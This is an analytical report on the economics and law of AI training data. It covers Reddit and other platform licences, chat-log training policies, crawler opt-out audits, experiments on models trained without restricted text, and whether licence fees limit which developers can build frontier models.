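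Privacy law limits AI developers that own a platform as well as those that buy its data. Owners may still need a legal basis for using what people post. In August 2024, after Ireland's data protection regulator took X to court, the company agreed to stop using certain posts by European users to train Grok.

Holding a minority stake in a platform is very different from owning it. OpenAI's Sam Altman held 8.7% of Reddit before its share sale, a stake potentially worth about $435 million (Robison, 2024, *Reddit’s reported $60 million data deal with Google*). As a shareholder, he benefits when Reddit sells to OpenAI's rivals. An 8.7% share of Google's $60 million would be about $5 million a year, before Reddit's costs and taxes.

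### Conversations with chatbots

Chatbot developers also collect conversations from their own users. According to OpenAI, people were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. At that rate, ChatGPT received more messages every two days than the roughly 4 billion posts and comments that Reddit's users write in a year.

Suppose the person with the broken dishwasher asks a chatbot for help. It suggests cleaning the filter, and the person returns an hour later to say this didn't work. The developer can learn that its model gave a poor answer and use the exchange to train its next model. For post-training, such an exchange may be more useful than a forum's votes because it shows how someone reacted to the developer's own product.

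But nobody else is in the conversation, so the log contains no advice from the person who replaced the same pump last month. The developer learns something new about the world only if the user reports it, for example by coming back to say that a new pump solved the problem. Chat logs are therefore a better substitute for forums as a record of what people want than as a source of answers.

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe an implicit exchange in which people get a free or subsidised service and the company gets rights to their data. The main developers don't offer their logs to competitors. Selling them would help a rival improve its chatbot and alarm users who have discussed their health or marriages. A new company has to attract its own users before it can collect similar data, while an established one can use its logs to improve its product and attract more. The strength of this effect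 depends on how much a developer still learns from new messages after collecting billions of them.

The main American developers all had some way of training on consumer chats at the end of 2025.

| Chatbot | Training on consumer chats | User's choice |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | On by default | Can opt out |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Depends on a setting that new users see already switched on | Can switch it off |
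| Gemini (Google) | On while the app saves the user's activity | Can turn off saving |
| Grok (xAI) | On by default | Can opt out |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | On by default in many countries | Can opt out |
| Meta AI (Meta) | On by default | No general opt-out, but some countries give a right to object |

Business customers usually get stronger protection. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google say that they don't train on such customers' chats by default.

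Anthropic changed its policy the most. Until 2025, it generally didn't train Claude on consumer chats. It then asked users to allow this, and extended storage from 30 days to up to five years for those who did. Anthropic had used its earlier policy to distinguish itself from competitors, so it presumably expected the data to be worth the complaints.

### What competition authorities have done

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wrote to Reddit on 14 March 2024, days before the company's initial public offering, about a non-public inquiry into its licensing of users' posts for AI training. Axios' *FTC launches inquiry into Reddit's AI deals, ahead of IPO* (2024) presents this as a sign that the agency was widening its examination of AI deals, which had focused on investments.

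But the inquiry may have had more to do with users' consent than with competition. According to The Express Tribune's *Reddit receives FTC inquiry on AI-related deals ahead of IPO* (2024), Reddit responded that it didn't believe it had engaged in any "unfair or deceptive trade practice", which is a term from consumer protection law. The FTC doesn't appear to have announced any result.

In December 2025, the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether Google uses publishers' pages and YouTube videos for AI on unfair terms. One of its concerns is that creators have to let Google use their videos, while YouTube's rules stop rival developers from training on them. If the Commission objects to that combination, Google might have to give creators more choice or rivals more access. Giving creators more choice wouldn't necessarily help rivals, since many creators might refuse all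 AI developers.

The Commission has also been examining whether the opt-out from AI search that Google announced after the British order in June 2026 is useful. *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July the Commission asked publishers whether they would use it. The Commission also asked about Google's decision in May to combine AI Overviews and AI Mode, and gave publishers until 28 August to respond.

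Stanciuc points out that a site that opts out may disappear from the part of the results page people see first, even if its ordinary ranking doesn't change. The opt-out could still make competition between developers fairer, because if many platforms used it, Google would have to negotiate for posts that a developer without a search engine must already license or risk being sued for using.

On 16 July 2026, the Commission also ordered Google to give competitors search data and to open its Android phone software to rival AI services, according to Euronews' *EU orders Google to open Android to rival AI services* (2026). Eligible search engines and AI chatbots will get daily search records for five years at cost-based prices. Google argued unsuccessfully for a filter that would have removed more than 90% of unique queries, according to Rijo's *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*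 (2026).

Unusual queries are especially valuable to a smaller competitor because it may never have received them before. They also carry a greater privacy risk, since a search for a rare illness in a small town could identify someone. A competitor can learn from search records that people who search for a dishwasher's error code often choose a particular Reddit thread, but the records don't include the thread itself. The competitor would still need Reddit's permission, or a favourable court ruling, to use what people wrote there.

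In September 2025, US District Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google to share some of its search index and user data with qualified competitors and to supply them with search results for up to five years. He also banned exclusive contracts for distributing products such as Google Search and Gemini. Google and the government appealed in early 2026. The ban covers distribution, so it doesn't stop Google from buying exclusive rights to a forum's posts. The order to supply results may help with Reddit more directly, because a search engine that Reddit blocks could still show links to Reddit threads if Google provides them.

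## What paid access does to training corpora and to model quality

A developer that neither owns a platform nor pays for access to one has to train on text that is still open, or scrape closed sites and risk a lawsuit. As more sites close, the open text comes from a narrower range of sources. Researchers have trained small models with and without the text from closed sites. Most of the losses they found are small, but the size of the loss depends a lot on what the remaining text covers.

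### How closure changes the mix

Suppose a corpus is 60% business and personal websites, 25% news and 15% forums. The sites that supply half of the news and nine-tenths of the forum text then disallow AI crawlers, and the developer complies.

| | Business and personal sites | News | Forums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anything closes | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| After closure, no licences | 81% | 17% | 2% |
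| After closure, with a forum licence | 69% | 14% | 17% |
| After closure, with a news licence | 69% | 29% | 2% |

These invented numbers show how a corpus can change in ways nobody chose. Business sites grow from three-fifths of the text to four-fifths because shops have little reason to hide their products from chatbots. With the forum licence, forums end up with a larger share than they started with because much of the news is still missing.

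Developers with different licences would also end up with different corpora, even if they collected open pages in the same way. This has begun to happen with news. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that the *Wall Street Journal*, *The Times* and *Le Monde* allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked others, and attributes the difference to licensing agreements.

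The change is slower in practice, because closing a site doesn't erase old copies of it. According to *Apertus* (2025), a paper on a family of open models from Switzerland, training datasets usually follow the rules a site had on the day of collection, if they follow them at all.

### How much of the web has closed

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), the best-known audit, examined the websites behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public corpora used to train many models. One sample contained the roughly 3,950 sites that supplied the most text, and another 10,000 sites chosen at random. The team used monthly copies from the Wayback Machine to track each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

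The team counted a token as restricted if its site completely blocked at least one crawler run by a listed AI developer or nonprofit archive. The restricted share of tokens in the three corpora rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% by April 2024. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. News sites, forums and social media drove most of the increase.

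These figures overstate what most developers lost, because a site that blocked one crawler often allowed another. In C4's largest sources, blocks on OpenAI covered 25.9% of tokens, compared with 13.3% for Anthropic, 9.8% for Google's AI crawler and 4.9% for Cohere, a smaller developer. Site owners may not have known which other crawlers to block. Only 1.0% of tokens came from sites that blocked Google's search crawler.

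Terms of service restricted far more text than robots.txt did. About 45% of C4's tokens came from sites whose terms forbade crawling or AI use, although the margin of error was wide. Most crawlers can't process such terms, so the terms matter mainly in court.

The audit ended about two months before Reddit began to block crawlers it hadn't approved, so it probably understates how closed forums are now. Elsewhere, the spread of rules about AI crawlers seems to have slowed. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) followed about 40,000 consistently popular sites and found an initial surge followed by slower growth, according to *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026).

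Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that by September 2025, 10.6% of the million most visited websites completely blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, as did 25.2% of the top thousand. Among news outlets, 55.4% of those that a media-rating site considered highly factual blocked GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those it rated low for factual accuracy.

It is less clear that the open corpora have become worse. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined FineWeb, a large public corpus built from Common Crawl, the nonprofit web archive that many developers use. Text from highly factual news outlets fell from 0.46% of FineWeb's 2020 release to 0.26% of its 2025 release. But the share of text that a quality filter rated as educational rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. The pages Common Crawl collects also change from one crawl to the next, so blocking may not explain either change.

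The newest audit, Lawenda's *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), covers ordinary websites. In October 2026, it checked every site that Common Crawl had recently recorded under the national domains of Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. Among the 3.4 million sites that responded, the share opting out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. These low figures are compatible with the 2024 audit because most websites are small and supply few tokens, and mainly the large ones restrict access.

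Common Crawl's lists also leave out many sites that block its crawler. When Lawenda drew a random sample from the full Slovak registry, 4.30% of the sites in it had opted out, and about a third of those were missing from Common Crawl's list. Researchers who use Common Crawl's data will therefore tend to underestimate how many sites have closed to crawlers.

Site owners often didn't choose to opt out themselves. In the Czech Republic and Slovakia, more than 70% of opt-outs came from a default set by a company that hosts online shops or websites. Such defaults applied on 60% to 95% of a company's sites, while at most 2.1% of owners switched on an opt-out that was off by default. Reddit's users are in much the same position, because one company decides whether developers may collect what millions of people wrote.

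At least one AI vendor at a workshop on opt-outs, held under the internet standards body IETF, thought there were still plenty of tokens. But a particular kind of text could be scarce even if the total supply is large.

### What researchers lost

Academics have fewer ways around a closed platform than AI companies do. Until 2023, many of them got Reddit data from Pushshift, the free archive that Anthropic's researchers used in 2021. Reddit cut off Pushshift's API access that May and later restored it only for moderators. Old copies of the archive still circulate, so researchers can still study how people argued on Reddit in 2019, but they need Reddit's cooperation to study this year's arguments at the same scale.

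Collecting a whole archive through Reddit's free non-commercial API would be slow. Losing a public copy of the conversations also makes AI harder to study. Outside researchers could use one to check whether a model is repeating a particular thread or has picked up a subreddit's prejudices, but for new posts only Reddit and its licensees can now do this.

Sites that want to stop AI companies from crawling them often block web archives too. Longpre and colleagues found that, among sites that restricted any crawler on the researchers' list, 83.4% restricted Common Crawl and 32.3% restricted the Internet Archive. More than 10,000 research articles reportedly cite Common Crawl, many of them on subjects other than AI.

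Stack Exchange is easier to preserve than Reddit because its users publish under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and redistribute their answers with credit. The site had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, but researchers could still download its answers from the Internet Archive and use them under that licence. Reddit's users grant their broad licence to the company, so nobody else has the same right to republish Reddit's archive.

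### Whose words a licence adds

A Reddit licence adds a lot of text from people who are younger, more often male and more often American than the world as a whole. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 22% of American adults said they used Reddit. The share was 44% among adults under 30, compared with 3% among those 65 or over, and 27% among men, compared with 17% among women. About half of Reddit's daily users were in the United States at the end of 2023.

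Stack Overflow draws on a narrower group. About 92% of the people who answered its 2022 developer survey were men, and roughly three in five were between 18 and 34.

These surveys describe everyone who uses the sites, not the smaller number who write most of the posts, so the text may be more or less skewed than the figures suggest. The sites' users also cast the votes, and a reward model trained on those votes learns which answers this group prefers, including on subjects where older people or women might choose differently.

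The effects also differ by language. When the *Apertus* team removed text from sites that had opted out by January 2025, it lost about 8% of its English tokens and 4% of those in other languages. Closure therefore removes a larger share of English text, but licences for Reddit and Stack Overflow mostly restore English. Neither licence does much for a developer that needs more Hungarian conversation. Free alternatives in other languages are fairly small. *The German Commons* (2025) collects 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text, about a seventh of Reddit's estimated archive.

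A Reddit licence could still make a corpus more representative. Organisations' and personal websites supply about half of the tokens in C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, while forums and social media supply between 5% and 15%. The young American men who are overrepresented on Reddit may not represent people in general, but their posts contain more of what ordinary people say to each other than a company's product pages do.

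### What developers disclose

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), developers report which of six kinds of source they used: public datasets, private datasets from third parties, scraped websites, users' data, synthetic data and anything else. The Commission has been able to enforce the requirement since 2 August 2026.

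Developers were slow to comply. In the months after the rule took effect in August 2025, OpenAI and Google released new models with only very brief descriptions of their data, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. On the day enforcement began, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported that even the summaries from Google, Anthropic and Mistral were hard to find. The lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80 summaries and 46 models without one, and notes that the EU's AI Office is investigating compliance.

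The summaries reveal little about how much a model relies on Reddit. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* found that xAI reported all six kinds of source and chose the largest size band for text, images, audio and video. For text, that band covers everything above 10 trillion tokens. Reddit's whole archive is about a tenth of that threshold, so a developer could add or remove it without changing the band it reports.

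The template also requires more detail about scraped websites than about paid ones. Developers have to list the largest domains they scraped, but they mainly have to state whether they have any licences and for what types of content. A forum is therefore easier to identify in a summary if a developer scraped its posts than if the developer paid for them.

California has its own disclosure law, but the first filings by OpenAI and Anthropic were just as general, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). Since outsiders can't see what frontier models were trained on, the best evidence on the value of restricted text comes from smaller models that researchers trained themselves.

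### General knowledge without restricted text

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec et al., 2025) is the most direct test. The researchers started with FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb, and made a second version without any site that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025. This removed 8% of the tokens. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens from each version, keeping everything else the same.

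The model trained without the opted-out sites averaged 42.8% on ten standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the one trained on the full data averaged 42.5%. That lead depends on one test, Winogrande, which measures how well a model works out what a pronoun refers to. Without Winogrande, the full-data model leads by 0.3 points. Both differences are too small to matter. When the team also removed 1,158 news publishers, which supplied about another 4% of the tokens, the average was 42.6%.

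The opted-out sites were more useful for specialised knowledge. The team took a model trained on 1.6 trillion permitted tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without major medical sites that had opted out. Adding those sites raised its score on biomedical research questions from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a test of health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%.

A much stricter approach is to use only text whose owners have given everyone permission to reuse it. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, old books, computer code and Stack Exchange. The collection leaves out Hacker News, a popular technology forum, because comments there have no open licence.

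"The Common Pile v0.1" compares 1.7-billion-parameter models, each trained on 28 billion tokens from a different corpus. The model trained on the paper's filtered collection beat one trained on ordinary web text from FineWeb on MMLU and ARC, which test academic and scientific knowledge, but did significantly worse on three tests of common sense. A larger model, Comma, with 7 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, beat older models of the same size and training length on more than half of the tests and did especially well on code.

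Open text was so scarce that Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to train a second version of Comma on two trillion tokens. Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size, beat both versions on most tests, but it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so the comparison can't show how much of its lead came from restricted text.

*open-sci-ref-0.02* (Nezhurina, Raj et al., 2025) reports a larger comparison, using 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 300 billion tokens each. FineWeb-Edu contains text under all kinds of licence, while the other three corpora in the table rely on permissively licensed text. Comma-0.1 is the training mixture made from the Common Pile.

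| Corpus | Average of 11 tests | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 57% | 26% | 21% | 67% | 77% |
| MixtureVitae | 56% | 39% | 49% | 55% | 71% |
| Comma-0.1 | 50% | 27% | 21% | 53% | 71% |
| Common Corpus (English) | 47% | 25% | 19% | 45% | 66% |

The models trained on Comma-0.1 and Common Corpus score well below the one trained on FineWeb-Edu. The MixtureVitae model comes close to the FineWeb-Edu model overall, but only because of MMLU and CommonsenseQA, on which the other three models score near chance. On the remaining nine tests, the FineWeb-Edu model leads by 64% to 59%. MixtureVitae contains many questions with answers and worked reasoning, which probably helps its model on tests in that format.

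Removing opted-out sites therefore shrinks a training corpus much less than removing everything without an open licence. A developer that respects opt-outs keeps millions of blogs and hobby sites whose owners have expressed no view, most of which it would lose if it insisted on open licences.

The more moderate rule is also practical for much larger models. *Apertus* applied it to 15 trillion tokens for models with up to 70 billion parameters. But the team didn't train an otherwise identical model with the opted-out sites included, so the project doesn't show how much excluding them affects model quality.

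### Recent facts

Fan and colleagues found almost no loss on questions about changing or political facts after they removed all the news publishers on their list, although news would seem to be the hardest source to replace. They also wrote 1,000 factual questions based on *New York Times* articles. The model trained on the full data answered 28.9% correctly, and the one trained without opted-out sites answered 27.5%. This difference of 14 questions could easily be chance.

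One reason is that other websites copy the news. The team searched for documents that shared a run of 50 tokens with a *New York Times* page. Removing opted-out sites only reduced the share of such documents from 0.354% to 0.267%, and many of the remaining matches were republished articles.

Forum answers are less likely than news to be available elsewhere. Stack Exchange had also opted out, and when the team inspected the remaining matches, they mostly found links and references to other websites instead of republished answers. Several other sites may still report an election result after a newspaper closes access, but there may be no other copy of the reply about the dishwasher pump if Reddit does the same.

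These tests cover events that happened before the team built the corpus. A chatbot depends on grounding for anything newer, whatever data its model was trained on.

### Everyday know-how and conversation

Two of the tests in the table are closer to what people discuss on forums. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most likely next step in an everyday activity, and PIQA tests whether it can solve ordinary physical problems. Models trained only on openly licensed text do consistently worse on both. Kandpal and colleagues point out that doing well on HellaSwag depends heavily on tutorials, personal blogs, and text about hobbies and sports, all of which are scarce in the Common Pile.

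This is some evidence that models learn things from informal writing that they don't learn from textbooks and patents, but not that a developer needs Reddit in particular. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, the models trained with and without opted-out sites both scored 42.0% on HellaSwag, and the dataset without those sites contained a larger share of personal blogs. Blogs may supply much of the same know-how for free. But FineWeb-Edu selects educational pages, so it probably contained little casual chat to begin with, and removing opted-out sites couldn't reveal much about the value of that chat.

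None of these tests involves an actual conversation. A model can choose the right answer from a list and still be bad at noticing that someone is upset or at asking a sensible follow-up question. Developers mostly teach these skills in post-training, where there is less evidence about the effects of restricted data.

The best result for forum data is still the improvement Alibaba's researchers got from Stack Exchange votes. But Stack Exchange's answers are openly licensed, so the result supports using forum votes without showing that developers have to pay for them.

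Post-training on freely usable data can also work well. *Multi-SFT* (2026) trained EuroLLM, a small European model, to follow instructions using only permissively licensed examples. The 1.7-billion-parameter version averaged 37.0% on multilingual tests, compared with 36.4% for the version trained by EuroLLM's developers. On English tests it averaged 29.1%, compared with 29.3%. The two versions differed in training method as well as data, and both are far too weak to be useful chatbots by current standards.

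In a narrower experiment, however, *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 1.2 percentage points when the model trained only on permissively licensed articles. This restriction also cut the number of training articles from 2,657 to 1,431, so the smaller training set may explain the drop. If so, adding any other 1,226 articles might have worked just as well as restoring the excluded ones.

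### Can synthetic data fill the gap?

Developers can also generate training text with a language model. This synthetic data is cheap and can take whatever form the developer needs, including conversations. If it could replace real threads, platforms would have much less to sell.

The results of Nezhurina and colleagues give some support for this. MixtureVitae, which includes a large synthetic portion, did far better than the two corpora of openly licensed human writing. The best corpus in the comparison, Nemotron-CC-HQ, also contains text that a model has rewritten, much of it as questions and answers. With a trillion tokens, it averaged 67%, compared with 60% for FineWeb-Edu.

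Nemotron-CC-HQ still depends on human writing, because a model produces its synthetic text by rewriting web pages. A developer could turn one copy of the dishwasher thread into ten exercises, but would need the thread first. MixtureVitae's synthetic exercises helped most on tests that resemble them, and MixtureVitae still trailed FineWeb-Edu by 12 points on HellaSwag.

Synthetic data works best when a computer can check it. A developer can generate a million programming problems, run the proposed solutions and keep the solutions that work. No program can check whether a certain dishwasher's pump tends to fail after five years. A model that wasn't trained on any reports of the fault can generate a convincing thread about it, but the thread will draw only on what the model learned from other data. Similarly, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas argue that computing power can replace some real data, but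 not diverse data covering unusual cases and new subjects.

Training each new model mostly on the output of the last one also risks model collapse, in which rare facts and unusual ways of speaking gradually disappear. Keeping the original human text in the training data greatly reduces this risk, which favours a developer that already has a large archive of it.

Synthetic data doesn't clearly avoid the legal problem either. Kandpal and colleagues excluded it from the Common Pile because the models that generate it have usually been trained on unlicensed text, and it isn't settled whether their output can carry an open licence. A developer that trains on the output of a stronger company's model, a practice called distillation, may also break that company's terms.

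### What small experiments can't show

Fan and colleagues trained their main models on 100 billion tokens. Qwen3 8B, which is much smaller than a frontier model, was trained on 360 times as many. At that scale, the effect of a missing source could grow, or it could shrink because a larger corpus is more likely to contain the same fact somewhere else.

Removing articles from a training corpus may hurt larger models more, partly because small models retain little of their training text. On the questions about *New York Times* articles, Qwen2.5 models with half a billion parameters answered 24.4% correctly, while those with 7 billion answered 36.4%. Removing an article only hurts a model that would have retained something from it, and larger models are more likely to do so.

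The medical results show the same pattern. When Fan and colleagues added the opted-out medical sites to the training data, scores on biomedical research questions rose by 1.6 points for a model that had already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens, but didn't improve for one that had seen only 90 billion. The team ran each test on a single pair of models, so chance may explain part of the difference.

The ranking of corpora can also change with model size. When Nezhurina and colleagues trained models on nine corpora, MixtureVitae ranked eighth at 0.13 billion parameters and fourth at 1.7 billion. These results don't show where it would rank for a model a hundred times larger.

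The standard tests leave out much of what people use chatbots for. Longpre and colleagues classified a sample of real ChatGPT conversations and found that more than 30% involved creative writing or role-play, while fewer than 1% concerned news. The sample came from a website for programmers and AI enthusiasts, so it may not be typical. But few standard tests measure whether a model can write a believable argument between two characters, a skill it might well learn from Reddit.

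None of these experiments removed Reddit alone from an otherwise complete corpus. A frontier developer could do that with a series of medium-sized models and get a good estimate of what the threads are worth. It would have little reason to publish the result while negotiating a licence, because a large effect would help Reddit ask for a higher price.

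## Whether data prices limit who can build frontier models

Google reportedly pays Reddit $60 million a year for access to its threads. That is about 0.03% of the $205 billion that Google's parent company, Alphabet, may put into capital spending in 2026, according to Fortune. A new company that had just raised $100 million would spend 60% of it on the same fee in one year. If every frontier developer needs licences like this one, data prices could limit the field to companies that were already rich.

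Data prices would limit who can build frontier models only if small developers had to pay roughly what large ones pay and the fees were large compared with the other costs of building one.

### Why a fixed fee weighs more on small developers

A flat licence fee is a fixed cost, so a fee of $60 million a year comes to 6 cents per user for a developer with a billion users, but $60 per user for one with a million. The fee is also largely a sunk cost, because a developer that fails can't get back what it has already paid.

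In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton explained how such costs limit the number of companies in a market. In a simple version, customers spend a total of $S$ a year and $N$ identical companies compete for it. Each new competitor shrinks the others' shares and also pushes prices down, so each company earns $S/N^2$ before fixed costs. Companies keep entering until those earnings only just cover the fixed cost, $F$, which gives

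$$N = \sqrt{\frac{S}{F}}$$

The table applies this formula to two invented markets. Each licence costs $60 million a year.

| | Frontier models | Smaller models |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' yearly spending ($S$) | $400bn | $8bn |
| Each developer's fixed cost without licences ($F$) | $10bn | $200m |
| Room for developers, no licences | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Room for developers, one licence each | 6.3 | 5.5 |
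| Room for developers, ten licences each | 6.1 | 3.2 |

The same licence fees can greatly reduce competition among developers of smaller models while barely affecting it at the frontier. Both markets start with room for six developers. If each developer buys ten licences, the frontier market still has room for six, because $600 million adds little to a cost of $10 billion, but the market for smaller models has room for only three.

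In this version, a larger market has room for more companies. Sutton's more important result is that when companies can win customers by spending more on quality, the leaders spend more to stay ahead as the market grows, so $F$ rises along with $S$ and the number of large companies stays small. Spending on computing power for AI fits this description well. The research group Epoch AI studied 45 frontier models and found that training costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 per year.

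Being able to outspend rivals matters much less for licence fees than for chips. A developer can spend $10 billion more than a rival on chips, but it can't spend $10 billion on licensing Reddit's data. It could spend that much on commissioning new writing from experts, though, and outspending rivals on data would then start to give it the kind of advantage it gets from chips.

The assumption that everyone pays the same fee is also doubtful. If Google's contract runs for three years, the other companies that signed with Reddit in January 2024 pay a combined total of only about $8 million to $12 million a year. The bargaining model predicts such discounts, because a small company usually gains less from a licence. A most-favoured-buyer clause could prevent them. The cost of negotiating could too, since a $200,000 contract may not be worth the lawyers' time.

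Higher input prices can also benefit a company that pays them, if they hurt its competitors more, as Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). Suppose that licences for ten platforms cost Google $600 million a year and drive out a competitor. If that competitor's customers then bring Google $1 billion in profit, Google comes out $400 million ahead.

The large developers haven't behaved as if they planned to price out their rivals. A company with that plan would argue that everyone has to pay for data, but Google says it can train on public pages without a licence, and OpenAI is defending fair use in court. Both companies could still benefit from high data prices that they didn't want.

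### The fee against real budgets

Frontier developers' budgets have grown so fast that the fee's share of them depends heavily on the year. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Google's yearly payment to Reddit would cover about 13 hours of spending at that rate. Euronews' *Anthropic swings to loss as massive compute bill looms over IPO* (2026) puts Anthropic's future compute bill at $895 billion, presumably spread over many years.

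Smaller developers rarely publish their costs, but two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to when they went public in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used the companies' filings to work out how much computing power each bought for research and development. That total includes experiments and abandoned models as well as the training runs that produce a finished model.

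| Budget | Amount | One licence at $60m | Ten licences at $600m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, capital spending, 2026 | up to $205bn | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| OpenAI, planned compute, 2026 | about $50bn | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Anthropic, compute, 2026 at the third-quarter rate | about $40bn | 0.15% | 1.5% |
| OpenAI, research compute, 2024 | about $5bn | 1.2% | 12% |
| Anthropic, compute, 2023 | $433m | 14% | 139% |
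| Z.ai, research compute, year to mid-2025 | $216m | 28% | 278% |
| MiniMax, research compute, year to September 2025 | $141m | 43% | 426% |
| A new company's funding round | $100m | 60% | 600% |

The figure for OpenAI's planned spending also comes from Epoch AI.

The $60 million a year that Google pays for Reddit data would have been a very high price for MiniMax and Z.ai. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs for the two companies' released models cost about $32 million at MiniMax (22.6% of its research compute) and $27 million at Z.ai (12.3%), so a year of Reddit data would have cost roughly twice as much as either company's runs. It would also have cost about 85% of MiniMax's revenue and more than all of Z.ai's, based on part-year figures for 2025 that Epoch AI collected. Neither company has a publicly known licence with Reddit.

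Anthropic's 2023 budget may be the most useful comparison, because the next frontier developer will probably start small too. A single licence would have added 14% to what Anthropic spent on compute that year. It could probably have raised that much extra money, but ten licences would have more than doubled its costs.

### A newcomer that needs ten licences

Suppose a new company wants to build a frontier model today and has to license data from ten platforms on Google's terms. Poleg reports in *The price of the frontier* that the most expensive training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as the run for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. If the company's final run costs $300 million and uses a tenth of its research compute, the same share as at OpenAI in 2024, it needs $3 billion for compute. The licences would add $600 million a year, or 20%.

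The company might save money by learning from the leaders which ideas work and running fewer experiments. If the final run used 22.6% of its research compute, as at MiniMax, it would need only $1.3 billion, and the licences would add 45% to that. Because the data fee is fixed, it becomes a larger share of the total whenever catching up gets cheaper.

However, few sellers can charge as much as Reddit. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list OpenAI's licence with the magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith at $16 million a year or more. If the other nine platforms each charged $16 million, all ten would cost $204 million, about 7% of a $3 billion compute budget. An investor willing to provide $3 billion for compute would be unlikely to refuse another $204 million for data.

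The newcomer has two other disadvantages that the fee doesn't reflect. Google and OpenAI trained on Reddit before it charged, so they have old copies and can test how much the threads improve a model before agreeing to a price. A newcomer usually has to buy the data without testing it first. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this the verification paradox: a buyer can't judge data without examining it, but a seller that lets a buyer examine everything has given the data away. The problem is milder than usual with Reddit because a newcomer can experiment on the old public copies that still circulate.

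A newcomer also has to pay for data before it has any customers, which may put investors off. Jurcys and Fenwick quote an investor in the AI music company Suno on what would have happened if it had started out with licences from record labels: "I probably wouldn't have invested in it". The investor thought Suno had to build its product "without constraints", so money wasn't the only objection. Suno trained without permission and, once established, settled with Warner Music and signed a licence in 2025. A company that did the same with Reddit posts would now face much more determined opposition in court than developers did before 2023.

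### Which developers have which conversations

Few companies buy data on a large scale. OpenAI was the buyer in 24 of the 73 public deals that Jia and colleagues collected, Google in 6 and the AI search company Perplexity in 3. The sample misses most of the market, since Jurcys and Fenwick put the number of content licences at about 280 by April 2026. Smaller buyers may also be less likely to announce their deals.

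The table compares developers' access to online conversation data. "None known" means that no deal or dispute over this data is public, though one may exist.

| Developer | Licensed conversations | Owned conversations | Disputed data | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Reddit, Stack Overflow | YouTube, chats with Gemini | Publishers' pages and YouTube videos | One of three leaders |
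| OpenAI | Reddit, Stack Overflow, Tumblr and WordPress | Chats with ChatGPT | News, books, YouTube transcripts | One of three leaders |
| Anthropic | None known | Chats with Claude | Reddit posts, books | One of three leaders |
| xAI | None known | X, chats with Grok | European users' posts on X | Behind the leaders |
| Meta | None known | Facebook, Instagram, chats with Meta AI | Books | Behind the leaders |
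| Mistral | None known | Chats with its own assistant | None known | Behind the leaders |
| Leading Chinese developers | None known | WeChat (Tencent), Douyin (ByteDance), Tieba (Baidu), chatbot logs | Answers from American models | Some months behind |
| Non-profit and academic groups | None known | Little or none | Little, if they respect opt-outs | Far behind |

OpenAI and Google, the only developers known to have licensed Reddit's data, are among the three leading developers, but the licences can't explain how they got there. Both were already leading when they signed in 2024, and both had already trained on Reddit without paying. They could afford licences because they were ahead, or because they had rich backers.

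Anthropic is the clearest exception, since it built frontier models without a known licence for conversations. Its case shows that a developer can do this without paying Reddit, but it doesn't show whether a developer can do without Reddit's posts, because Anthropic's researchers used them in 2021 and Reddit accuses the company of collecting many more. If courts had enforced payment from the start, Anthropic would have had to pay for the posts or do without them when it was smaller.

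Owning a large social network evidently isn't enough to lead in frontier AI. Meta and xAI have huge supplies of conversation that nobody can take away from them, yet both trail Anthropic.

Computing power explains more of the ranking, though not all of it. Epoch AI roughly estimates that, at the end of 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the most computing power, Anthropic had much less than OpenAI, and xAI (listed as SpaceXAI) was probably fifth. Anthropic's strong position with less compute suggests that methods and staff matter a great deal, although the company has since increased its spending very quickly.

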